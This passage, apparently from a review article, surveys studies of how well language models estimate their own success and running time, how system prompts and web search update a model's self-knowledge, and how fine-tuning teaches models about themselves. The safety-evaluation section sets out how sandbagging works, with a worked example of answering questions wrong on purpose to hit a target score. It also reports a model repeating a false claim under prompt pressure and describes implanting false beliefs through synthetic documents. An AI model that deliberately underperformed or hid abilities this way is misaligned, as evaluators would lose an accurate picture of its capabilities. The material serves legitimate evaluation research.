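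Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut tested estimates of that kind in December 2025, in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* Their first experiment used 1,140 Python tasks and models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model read a task and gave a percentage chance of solving it in one attempt, and the attempts were run separately. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a very costly mistake. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

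Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at telling tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and the ability to tell the two kinds of task apart seemed to improve. Most Claude models were still worse at telling them apart than several Llama and GPT models, and those two families showed no trend.

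In the second experiment, each model received nine programming contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. On average, the model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining them all. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

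Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the context, so the models could learn from them. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the time, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and earned roughly nothing.

Every model's average estimate of its chance of success stayed above 50%, even though it could solve only half the tasks. The successful models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve, so they earned more mainly by becoming more cautious. The prompt had told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, and agents without that instruction may learn less.

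The third experiment used 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in software projects. Five OpenAI models and five Claude models could make up to 70 tool calls per task, and after each call they estimated their chance of success. Every Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this test, became substantially less so. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models got to know each task. Models with reasoning switched on gave no better estimates than the others, so the lack of reasoning probably doesn't explain the poor results in the first two experiments.

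### Estimates during and after the work

Models don't seem to judge finished work more accurately than they predict future attempts, even though finished work should be easier to judge. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that requires changes to several files. For each task, one session of a model wrote a fix, and another session of the same model inspected it and estimated the chance that it was correct.

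| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Fixes counted as successes only if they passed automated tests. The tests may have wrongly rejected some good fixes, so some "overconfident" estimates could have been correct, but such errors would have to be very common to explain gaps of 34 to 55 points.

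Estimates made before the work began had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.64, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for later estimates. The difference for each model could be due to chance, but the earlier estimates scored higher for all three. One model first gave itself a 45% chance of success because the fix required the exact name of a browser setting. Its estimate rose to 82% after it saw a plausible fix, but the fix failed.

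Opus 4.5 switched from overconfidence to underconfidence partway through its tasks. Its average estimate of success was 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, ten points below its actual success rate. Its confidence also fell slightly more on tasks it went on to pass than on those it failed. The same weights produced all of these estimates, so a single low estimate is weak evidence of what a model learned in training.

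The Sonnet models in the third experiment, by contrast, grew more confident as they worked. The prompts may explain the difference, since Kaddour and colleagues told the model to look for signs of confusion.

### Confidence from familiar problems

Models may be overconfident partly because they recognize problems. Four models in *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025) wrote science, technology, engineering and medicine tasks that they judged difficult but feasible, and confirmed that judgment when prompted again. Software then made three altered versions of each task by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changing the numbers by about 15%. The model could solve an altered task or declare it infeasible.

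GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each labeled 79% of the altered tasks infeasible, Mistral Large 58% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that memorized solutions made the models overconfident about the original tasks. A model that has seen hundreds of worked answers to a standard exercise could well treat all problems of that type as easy.

The experiment gives only indirect support for this. The researchers didn't check whether the original problems were in the training data or whether the models could solve them. The alterations may have broken some tasks, since the researchers checked only a 10% sample by hand. They also changed the request, from a one-word verdict to a verdict with a solution. And if the models could still solve the altered tasks, they underestimated themselves by rejecting them.

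### Estimates of running time

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested four models on 68 tasks, from writing a "hello world" program to summarizing a document. Each model estimated how many seconds it would need and was then timed.

| Model | Median ratio of estimated to actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
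| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two OpenAI models took much less time than they predicted. The two open models, which ran on Garikaparthi's own hardware, usually took longer than they predicted, and their correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero.

Models could tell which of two tasks would take longer when the difference was large. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, they were right 46% to 58% of the time. In 11 of those pairs, the task that looked harder finished sooner, and GPT-5 got only two of them right. This suggests that GPT-5 judged time by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is weak because in some pairs the two times differed by less than a second.

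The estimates also didn't account for time spent on reasoning. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B writes three to five times as much text, and its median ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.59, so it underestimated even more. GPT-5's median ratio fell from 7.8 at the lowest reasoning effort to 3.8 at the highest, which made it look better calibrated, largely because it had become slower.

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer agents in October on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. They asked each agent to forecast how many minutes the task would take, then ran it on the task in a separate session with no time limit.

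| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical error, in either direction | Average ratio of forecast to actual time | Median actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 times | 1.3 | 13 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 times | about 3 | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 times | 1.4 | 10 minutes |

The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three. The forecasts did rise with actual time, roughly in proportion.

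Earlier agents did worse at this. In a preliminary study, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast about an hour and a half for almost every program they had to rebuild. Opus 4.8 happened to take 85 minutes on average, so it looked well calibrated. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes on average, and its average forecast was four times too long. Rather like Model A in the example, Opus 4.8 had a sensible average forecast but little ability to tell one task from another.

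Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked the three newer agents how long a finished task had taken. With timestamps and tool durations in the context, Sol's typical error was a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed the time cues and the agents' hidden reasoning, Sol's error grew to 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's reached about 2.6. The agents had apparently been reading the time from their context. Short exam questions caused much of the error, and without them the three agents' errors were between 1.4 and 2.0.

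### Does staleness explain the errors?

The results on success mostly contradict the staleness explanation, which predicts that models will underestimate their success. Every model that Barkan's and Kaddour's groups tested was overconfident on average, both before starting a task and after finishing it. Staleness could still be lowering estimates that would otherwise be even higher.

Old text about models probably doesn't explain the trend among Claude models. If it kept a model's estimates at the same level while its ability rose, overconfidence would shrink, but discrimination wouldn't improve. Discrimination seemed to improve in these models. GPT and Llama models should also have shown the same trend, but they didn't.

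Opus 5 is a clearer exception. In the preliminary studies for *AgentTime*, it usually rated its finished programs more than 10 points below their actual scores, while GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own. But Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks, so it had almost no room to overestimate. A general tendency to avoid giving itself perfect scores could have produced the same result.

Staleness looks more plausible as an explanation of time estimates, though the outdated information seems to be about who does the work rather than how fast the models are. GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave human-scale estimates for tasks they finished in seconds. Most text about how long work takes describes people, and much of it dates from before AI could do the work. Stale self-knowledge doesn't explain the estimates, because earlier chatbots also answered in seconds.

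The newer agents don't simply repeat human durations either. Across 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko varied whether they asked about the agent's own time or someone else's. Claude Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol's were about three times longer. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. But on short tasks, neither agent estimated that it would be faster than a person, so repeating human durations could still explain the overestimates on Garikaparthi's short tasks.

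The lack of an internal clock is a simpler explanation, especially since the same weights can run quickly on one machine and slowly on another. That explanation fits the large effect of removing time cues. It also fits the open models' underestimates, which are hard to explain if models just assume they work at human speed.

But the lack of a clock doesn't explain why the newer agents' guesses are usually too high. The best explanation so far is that the model starts from text about human work and can't correct its guess without a clock or a record of its own runs.

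### An experiment that could separate the causes

None of these studies compares a model's estimates with the results of its predecessors. Researchers could do this in three steps:

1. They take several generations of one developer's models and run each of them 20 times on the same unpublished tasks. They also time people on the tasks and have experts rate how hard the tasks look.
2. In fresh sessions, they ask the newest model for its chance of success and its running time on each task.
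3. They test how well the estimates follow the newest model's own results, its predecessors' results, and the human times and ratings.

For success, the third step could use the equation

estimate = a + b × own success rate + c × predecessors' success rate + d × apparent difficulty

If c is clearly above zero, the predecessors' record affects the estimates even when the newest model's own success rate and the apparent difficulty stay the same.

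For example, suppose the newest model passes 80% of the tasks in each of two groups that look equally hard, while its predecessors passed 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. If the model estimated its pass rate at 90% for both groups, that would point to general optimism. If it estimated 95% for the first and 85% for the second, the gap would suggest that its predecessors' failures still affected its estimates. Both pairs of estimates are 10 points too high on average, so a study that measures only average overconfidence can't distinguish them.

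The predecessors might also have failed because of a difficulty the experts overlooked. A stronger test would compare two models of equal ability, as Kadavath and colleagues did, but give one of them older text about AI. If the staleness explanation is right, that model should make lower estimates.

For running time, researchers could replace the success rates with durations and run the same weights at different speeds. Garikaparthi notes that some providers already offer one model in different speed modes, so this part would be fairly easy.

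| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Outdated text about AI | Estimates follow predecessors' success rates and running times |
| Text about human work | Time estimates follow human durations |
| No internal clock | Forecasts stay the same when the provider changes the speed |
| General optimism | Success estimates are similarly high whatever the predecessors' record |
| Memorized solutions | Success estimates are higher for published problems than for equally hard new ones |

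Several of these could be true at once. Testing the last explanation would also require a set of published problems.

### Planning, delegating and declining

An agent that expects a one-hour repair to take three hours may propose a quick but unnecessary workaround. Garikaparthi recommends that developers use external timers, logs of past durations and automatic time limits instead of a model's own estimates. A timer helps an agent track the time it has spent on a task, but not predict how long the task will take. GPT-6 Astra, which could check a clock, ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested duration, yet its forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.9.

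If people accepted all work that an agent gave at least a 70% chance of success and reviewed only the rest, they would let through a lot of bad work. Kaddour and colleagues found that 62% of the estimates they collected for failed tasks were at least 70%. Asking the model to look for bugs before it gave an estimate lowered this share to 45%, from 72% in an ordinary review.

A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. For 87% of tasks, all three models tested agreed before the work began on whether the agent would pass or fail, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

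Agents also use these estimates to decide whether to attempt a task. In the contract experiment, models' decisions were consistent with their stated chances of success, so wrong estimates led to wrong decisions.

Models can discover overconfidence more easily than underconfidence, because they only see results for tasks they accept. An agent that declines a task because of an outdated belief gets no evidence that the belief is wrong. Developers could get that evidence by having the agent attempt a random sample of the tasks it would normally decline.

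### Self-estimates in safety evaluation

Safety evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into a computer network. Asking the model is a poor substitute for testing it. A model that denies having an ability may be relying on an outdated belief, refusing to help, or hiding the ability, while one that claims an ability may be as overconfident as models are in ordinary programming. Its answer might help evaluators decide what to test first, but they still need to see what the model does with suitable tools and several attempts.

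How well a model predicts its own success also affects how dangerous it is. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed step in a cyberattack can expose the attacker, so an agent that can predict which steps will fail is more useful to a criminal.

The same knowledge would help a model with sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below its real ability. Suppose a model wants to score 60 on a test with 100 questions. It expects to answer every question correctly but would actually get 70% right. It answers 40 questions wrong on purpose and gets 70% of the other 60 right, for a score of 42. Barkan and his coauthors expect that evaluators could notice misses this large.

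That protection would weaken if models got better at predicting their own success. The models in the study are now about a year old or older, and the Sonnet models already made much better decisions after seeing the results of a few contracts. A test that gives a model no feedback could therefore underestimate how well an agent with a log of its past results can choose what to attempt.

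## Updating self-knowledge through the prompt and web search

A developer can't retrain a model whenever a product changes, but it can change the text the model receives at the start of each session. The model calculates its next words from both its weights and its context, so a clear statement in the context can override what it learned in training. For example, Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 gave the date of Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because of its knowledge cutoff and because it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election.

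The correction works only while that line is in the context, so in an app with a different prompt, the same model could go back to denying the fact. Developers also use prompts as a quick fix for other problems. Anthropic reports that prompt updates largely dealt with weaknesses in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to users in distress, and that it is working on a training fix for later models.

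A prompt can also override a correct belief. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more willing to follow a system prompt's instruction to repeat a false claim. A model that accepts corrections from its prompt will presumably also accept some of the prompt's mistakes, such as an outdated list of products.

### The Opus 5 prompt of July 2026

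The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 has to cover events since the end of May, when the model's reliable knowledge stops.

| Part of the prompt | What it tells the model | Could text from before June have included it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The selected model is Claude Opus 5 | No |
| Other current models | Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 | Only Haiku 4.5 |
| Products | Claude Code, a browser agent, a spreadsheet agent, a Slack interface and others | Some of them |
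| Suspension | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June and restored them on 1 July | No |
| Rerouting | Opus 5 answers some questions that users put to Fable 5 | No |
| Date | The current date and time | No |

The suspension is an example of a fact that a model could not have learned in training. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June and cut off access three days later to comply with US export controls. A model with a May cutoff could treat a user's question about this as fiction, much as Gemini 3 did with news from 2025. The prompt identifies this notice as the model's only source on these events and instructs the model to confirm them. It also instructs the model to look for newer information if it can search, because the notice may be out of date. Willison (2026) quoted the passage in August as a way to prevent wrong answers about the export controls.

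Anthropic's safeguards redirect some questions, such as those about cybersecurity, from Fable 5 to Opus 5. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the rerouting notice in Opus 5's prompt states only that redirection is possible. If Anthropic uses the same text in a redirected chat, it correctly identifies Opus 5 as the model answering but wrongly calls it the "currently selected" model, because the user selected Fable 5.

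Users can also switch models mid-conversation. The prompt includes a warning that earlier messages giving another model's name or cutoff may still be accurate. This should keep Opus 5 from "correcting" those messages or adopting the old name. The warning doesn't cover an earlier model's statements about its abilities.

Under the prompt's cutoff instructions, the model should answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. It should neither confirm nor deny claims about later events that it can't check. This helps keep the model from accusing users of making up news, but it also means the model should stay noncommittal even when a user correctly tells it about a new feature.

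The date is the one item here that the harness fills in automatically. In the similar prompt for Fable 5.1, the date comes a few lines from the end. Willison (2026) points out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that this position makes sense for caching. Providers can save work by reusing their processing of an opening passage that is identical in every session, and a changing date near the top would prevent that.

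The harness could supply other facts about the session in the same way. The July prompt lists web search, file creation and memory as features users can switch on or off, but it does not show which are on in the current chat. A line generated from the live settings would be more useful to a model deciding whether it can search.

The prompt also limits what the model should try to answer. According to the prompt, Claude's product knowledge "ends here" and details may have changed. For questions about prices, message limits or how to use the app, the model should say it doesn't know and point to Anthropic's help pages. Some users will get a referral instead of an answer, but they won't get an outdated price.

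### Looking for a tool before denying an ability

Anthropic's prompts for Opus 4.7 address false denials more directly. The chat app uses tool search, so the model doesn't see every tool's description at first. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the model's prompt page, includes the original text of 16 April. That text requires the model to run a tool search before concluding that it lacks access to the user's location, calendar, files or past conversations. A statement that it has no access is "only correct after tool_search confirms no matching tool exists".

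The April prompt applies the same idea to actions. If a user asks Claude to post an update in a team's wiki, it should look for a connected service that can post it, and offer a draft to copy only if it finds none. Claude should also try its tools before asking the user for missing information.

By 30 October Anthropic had replaced this passage with a broader one, which explicitly tells the model that its visible tool list is partial and that it should search for tools freely. A request such as "did my team win last night" may need two searches, one to find out which team the user means and another to find a source of scores. The model also has to read an instruction file before it creates or edits a document, even before it opens the user's own file. Anthropic can presumably revise such a file without changing the prompt or the weights.

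Unlike a list of abilities, this rule stays correct when Anthropic adds or removes a tool. But the model still has to apply it when a familiar disclaimer is the most likely continuation. A tool search also can't show whether the model has gained a skill through training, such as the ability to prove a difficult theorem. Anthropic published the text without measurements, so it's unclear how many false denials the rule prevents.

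*Claude Opus 4.7*, an unofficial copy of the live prompt from 17 April, lists another section, "search_first", at the very top of the rules on behavior. The published April prompt has no such section. If the copy is genuine, Anthropic probably uses several versions of the prompt. It publishes one for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off, but it doesn't publish the versions it uses when search is on. That may also be why the published July prompt for Opus 5 has no instruction to look for tools.

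### How the prompt itself goes out of date

The three published versions of the Opus 4.7 prompt describe the same weights at different times:

| | 16 April | 30 October | 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent models | Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Place of Opus 4.7 | "the most advanced and intelligent model" | From an earlier generation | From an earlier generation |
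| Reliable knowledge ends | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2026 |

Anthropic's page has no entry between April and the end of October. Fable 5, which Anthropic ranks above its Opus models, came out on 9 June, so the latest published text about Opus 4.7 gave the wrong rank for the model for nearly five months. Superlatives like this can go out of date even faster. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) has the same phrase about Opus 4.5 in an entry of 18 January, and Opus 4.6 followed 18 days later. The later wording for Opus 4.7 is safer because it describes the model as belonging to an earlier generation, which will stay true after new releases.

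At the start of September, Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of its prompt page, still had only the launch-day entry for Fable 5. That entry lists Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 among the newest models and doesn't mention Fable 5's suspension, which began three days later. So Anthropic told Opus 5 about the suspension but, judging by the published text, didn't tell Fable 5. Fable 5 could not have learned about it in training either, because its cutoff was in January. An unpublished version of its prompt may have included the notice.

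Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the product section of the next model's prompt also lacks the notice, but it may be unnecessary there. Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a cutoff of June 2026, so its training data could include reports of the suspension, though probably not of the return on 1 July. Newer training data likewise made the line about the president unnecessary.

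The newest published prompt, from 9 November, replaces Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in the list of models and otherwise changes little from October. It doesn't mention Claude Meetings, which Anthropic began to roll out on 12 November and which brings Claude into Google Meet calls to take notes and answer questions. Opus 4.7 could therefore tell a business customer that Claude can't join calls. The prompt also still leaves out the June suspension, so a model with a January cutoff would have to search to find out about it.

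Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, writes that prompts have to keep up with changing models and products. Willison, who keeps an archive of Anthropic's prompts, has GPT-5.6 Luna summarize each change. He tells it to skip new model names, cutoffs and product lists because every new prompt updates them, although these changes matter most for a model's knowledge of itself.

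### What the prompts leave out

These updates don't reach the API, so an outside developer who builds on Opus 4.7 has to supply the date, the model's name and any product facts. Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office work, presumably have their own prompts, but Anthropic doesn't publish them.

Even for the chat app, the published prompt is only part of what the model receives. In April, Willison asked Claude to list its tools and got 23, including ones for weather, maps, recipes and sports scores. In September, he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations, which the published prompt no longer mentions, and the model described detailed rules for using it. According to its answer, the app adds separate blocks of instructions for memory, web search, file creation and other features. This is the model's own account, but it deserves more trust than a claim about the model's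 inner workings because a model can copy out text from its context.

These omissions matter to anyone investigating a false denial. If a researcher pastes the published prompt into the API and asks Claude whether it can check the weather, "no" would be correct, because Claude doesn't have the weather tool there.

There is less to examine for other developers. In April, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat apps. The prompts for ChatGPT and Gemini may well contain similar notices about names, dates and features, but without official text, outsiders can't tell when OpenAI or Google last updated them. OpenAI does publish help pages and release notes, which ChatGPT could look up if it searched the web.

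The prompts contain almost nothing about how well a model performs. The July prompt describes Opus 5 as "a powerful model for complex challenges", which doesn't help it judge whether it can finish a particular programming job. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2 has a table of benchmark results, but the November prompt gives only the model's name and its place in the product line. Anthropic could copy the scores into the prompt, but a log of the model's own recent results would probably be more useful, as it was for several models in the contract experiment.

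### When a model decides to search

Web search can supply newer facts than any prompt, but only if the model runs a search. A question about tonight's trains is obviously about the present, whereas nothing in "Can you turn this recording into slides?" suggests that the answer may have changed since training. A model that learned in training that it can't process audio may therefore answer no without searching.

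In a hypothetical example, a model searches on 60% of the questions whose answers have changed since its training. It finds a current page in 90% of those searches and relies on that page 90% of the time. It therefore gives the new answer to about 49% of the questions (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9). A search engine that always found a current page would raise this only to 54%, while searching on every one of these questions would raise it to 81%.

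Anthropic's prompts mostly leave the model to judge which of its beliefs may be outdated. Opus 5's prompt instructs it to point users to web search wherever its knowledge "could be superseded", and gives current events and officeholders as examples. The model's beliefs about its own abilities can be just as outdated, but they don't resemble these examples, so the model may overlook them.

A rule tied to a topic avoids this problem. The October and November prompts for Opus 4.7 have one for children's over-the-counter medicines. If search is available, the model must find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory, however confident it is. A similar rule could make the model check current documentation before it says anything about what Claude can or can't do.

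The July prompt comes close to this for one product, the Slack interface Claude Tag. When users want more information about it, the model can search Anthropic's documentation. For products that the prompt doesn't mention, the model sends users to the website. Reading the documentation would help with questions such as whether the app has a voice mode, but the model would still have to find the page for the right product and plan.

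A model with web search available can still give an outdated answer, as Claude did in the Tom's Guide test, or dismiss the search results, as Gemini 3 did.

### Agents that ignore elapsed time

An agent faces a similar decision about facts it looked up earlier in the same conversation. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind *Dated Data*) tested whether agents notice when such facts have gone stale. In each conversation in its dataset, TicToc, the agent has already called a tool and can answer the user's last question either from the old result or by calling the tool again. For example, if the agent had looked up a stock price, the right choice depends on whether it did so three seconds or three hours ago.

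The 76 scenarios range from tax rules and archives, which seldom change, to live auctions. The researchers wrote four sample conversations for each scenario, and GPT-4o generated more like them. 1,864 conversations remained after filtering by GPT-4.1 and by hand. Each has three versions that differ only in the time before the last question. The gaps average three minutes, three days and three months in the slowest scenarios, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours in the fastest.

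At least five people judged whether the agent should call the tool in each version, and the researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear preference. They then scored 18 models as follows:

score = ½ × (share of calls made when people wanted one + share of calls avoided when people didn't)

A model that always calls the tool gets 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%, the same as random guessing.

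Without any information about time, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, some models improved, but none scored above 65%. Stating the elapsed time, as in "2 minutes passed", removed the need to subtract timestamps, but it added at most about 4 points and made no difference for most models.

The timestamps made most models call tools more often, even when people preferred an answer from the old result. Suppose that with timestamps, a model makes 80% of the calls people wanted, up from 50%, and 65% of the calls they didn't want, up from 40%. Its score rises only from 55% to 57.5%. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even among conversations with similar gaps. They may treat the number of turns as a sign that a result is old.

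Reasoning hardly helped. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning contained a timestamp in only 1% to 3% of cases, so the models mostly didn't use the information they had.

The models are all at least about a year old now, and newer ones may do better. TicToc also tests facts in the context, not beliefs in the weights. Beliefs from training are harder to judge in one respect, because they have no timestamps. The Opus 5 prompt gives a cutoff and the current date, so the model could work out how old its beliefs may be. But Cheng and colleagues give reason to doubt that it will do so without being told to. In the OLMo 2 experiments, stating a year in the prompt often changed the year the model gave but rarely changed its verb tenses.

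A reminder in the system prompt to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect in TicToc. Longer instructions, with example rules for when to call a tool, helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini substantially but did little for most others. Fine-tuning five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on the human preferences greatly improved all of them on scenarios not seen in training.

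## Updating self-knowledge by further training

Fine-tuning taught the models in the TicToc study when to look a fact up again. Teaching a model what it can do is harder, because a developer can measure its abilities only after training it, and teaching it the results means training it again, which may change those abilities.

Suppose a finished model fixes 60% of the bugs in a test. The developer writes examples in which the model gives its success rate as 60% and fine-tunes the model on them. If the new version fixes 70%, the rate it learned to give is accurate only for the previous version.

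### Training models on their own record

Blandfort and Pawar tested this kind of training on four models from different families in the last experiment of *Strangers to Themselves*. They needed a behavior that differs between models, because otherwise a model could do well by describing AI in general. They chose how much the wording of yes-or-no questions about a model's tendencies affects its answers, and measured this in 151 categories. If a model expresses a wish for more power 70% of the time when that requires answering "yes" and 50% when it requires answering "no", its gap is 20 points. These gaps have little in common from one model to another.

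Each training example showed several questions of one type and asked in how many of 100 similar questions the model would answer yes. The correct completion was the model's own measured number, such as 83. Blandfort and Pawar then compared predicted and measured gaps in 40 categories that they had kept out of the training. The first three columns of numbers are correlations:

| Model | Before training, with its own behavior | After training, with its new behavior | After training, with its old behavior | Shift in the gap |
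|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves, and DeepSeek improved from worse than useless to fairly good. But the training also changed their behavior, by 27 points in Llama's case.

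The paper's commentary doesn't quite match these numbers. According to the commentary, the trained Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but in the table its answers fit its new behavior better than its old behavior. Qwen shows the pattern the commentary attributes to Llama. Two columns may have been swapped. Either way, the two scores after training differ most for Llama, less for Qwen and hardly at all for Gemma and DeepSeek, and the models' behavior shifted in the same order. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a description fits old and new behavior equally well when the behavior has barely changed.

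Correlations also ignore a shift that is the same in every category, so these may hide some of the error in what Llama learned.

The models' self-reports improved mostly on the kind of question used in training. On DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, self-reports improved for all four models. For three of them, predictions based only on other models' behavior also improved, apparently because training had made those three more typical. Blandfort and Pawar subtracted the change in these outside predictions and found remaining gains of 0.07 to 0.29 in correlation.

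The results were worse for knowledge of ability. After training, the correlation between self-reported and actual accuracy across exam subjects fell from 0.23 to 0.20 for Gemma and from −0.13 to −0.28 for DeepSeek. The training examples contained nothing about accuracy, so a model might still be able to learn its accuracy from a record of it. But the results suggest that a developer would have to supply that record, because practice in describing one thing about itself doesn't make a model better at describing others.

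Blandfort and Pawar also tried a second version, which asked models for the difference between their own rate and a typical model's. This version raised the adjusted gain on DiscrimEval to 0.40 for Gemma, but DeepSeek's was −0.04.

A third set of 30,000 examples followed Binder and colleagues in asking about a single upcoming answer, such as its second word. A different Qwen model took part in this test:

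| Model | Correct predictions of single answers | Correlation of self-reported rates with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 38% to 43% of the time. The models learned to predict their next answer but not their behavior across many situations.

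This fits the hypothesis that the computation behind an answer contains properties of that answer but no long-run rates. If so, fine-tuning can teach a model to describe a single answer using information already in that computation. For rates, it can only make the model memorize a number for each type of question, which would go out of date like any other memorized fact.

Blandfort and Pawar present this as an interpretation and suggest ways to test it. In one test, researchers would show a model a whole set of questions and ask for its overall rate, then ask about each question separately and average the answers. If models have trouble combining many cases, the averages should be more accurate than the overall estimates.

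### Whether repeated rounds converge

A developer could measure the retrained model and train again on the new results. Let b(0) be the measured rate before any of this training and b(k) the rate after round k. In round k, the developer teaches the latest measurement, b(k−1). Even if the model learns it perfectly, the training moves the actual rate to b(k), so

remaining error after round k = b(k) − b(k−1)

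The error is exactly the size of the latest shift. Repeating the process helps only if the shifts shrink. Here are three rounds with invented success rates:

| Round | Shrinking shifts: taught → actual | Error | Alternating shifts: taught → actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% → 70% | 10 points | 60% → 70% | 10 points |
| 2 | 70% → 74% | 4 points | 70% → 60% | −10 points |
| 3 | 74% → 75.6% | 1.6 points | 60% → 70% | 10 points |

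With shrinking shifts, each shift is 0.4 times the one before, and the rate settles at about 76.7%. More generally, if every shift is at most q times the previous one and q is below 1, the error after round k is at most q^(k−1) times the first error. With alternating shifts, the model's self-knowledge stays out of date. This could happen if a model works more carefully after learning that it often fails, then less carefully after learning that it has improved.

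*Strangers to Themselves* reports only one round, so it can't show whether the shifts shrink with more rounds. Under the paper's formula for further rounds, each round starts from the original model and changes only the measurements. This should keep side effects from building up, but it doesn't guarantee convergence.

Measurement noise also limits how many rounds are useful. If the developer tests 100 bug fixes per round, chance alone typically moves the measured rate by 4 or 5 points, so the errors in rounds 2 and 3 of the shrinking case would be too small to detect. The gaps for Gemma and DeepSeek moved by 4 or 5 points in the first round, so a second round might not be worthwhile for them.

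A developer can avoid most of the problem by doing this training last, after the stages meant to improve the model's abilities. But even if the training converges perfectly, the model's self-knowledge is accurate only for the setup the developer tested, and a better harness can raise the success rate the day after release. The developer can instead put the latest measurement in the prompt, which doesn't alter the weights, and replace it when the harness changes, though reading the number might still affect how the model works.

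### Documents written for the model

Teaching a model about a new feature is simpler than teaching it about a success rate, because describing a feature doesn't usually change whether it exists. The developer can write about the feature and train the model on the text. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat a chosen fact as true. The developer then trains the target model to predict these documents, much as in pretraining.

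In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how firmly models hold beliefs implanted this way. They mostly used false facts, since a model might already know a true one. For each of 24 facts, they wrote a detailed account of a world where it was true and had a model turn the account into documents. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, each starting with a special marker, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. When they trained without the marker and the web pages, the model brought up the fact in answers to unrelated questions.

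The researchers compared this method with persuasive system prompts and with direct edits to the weights. They tested whether models used the fact without being reminded of it. For instance, a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. Models given the prompts or trained on the documents usually passed such tests, but models with edited weights mostly failed.

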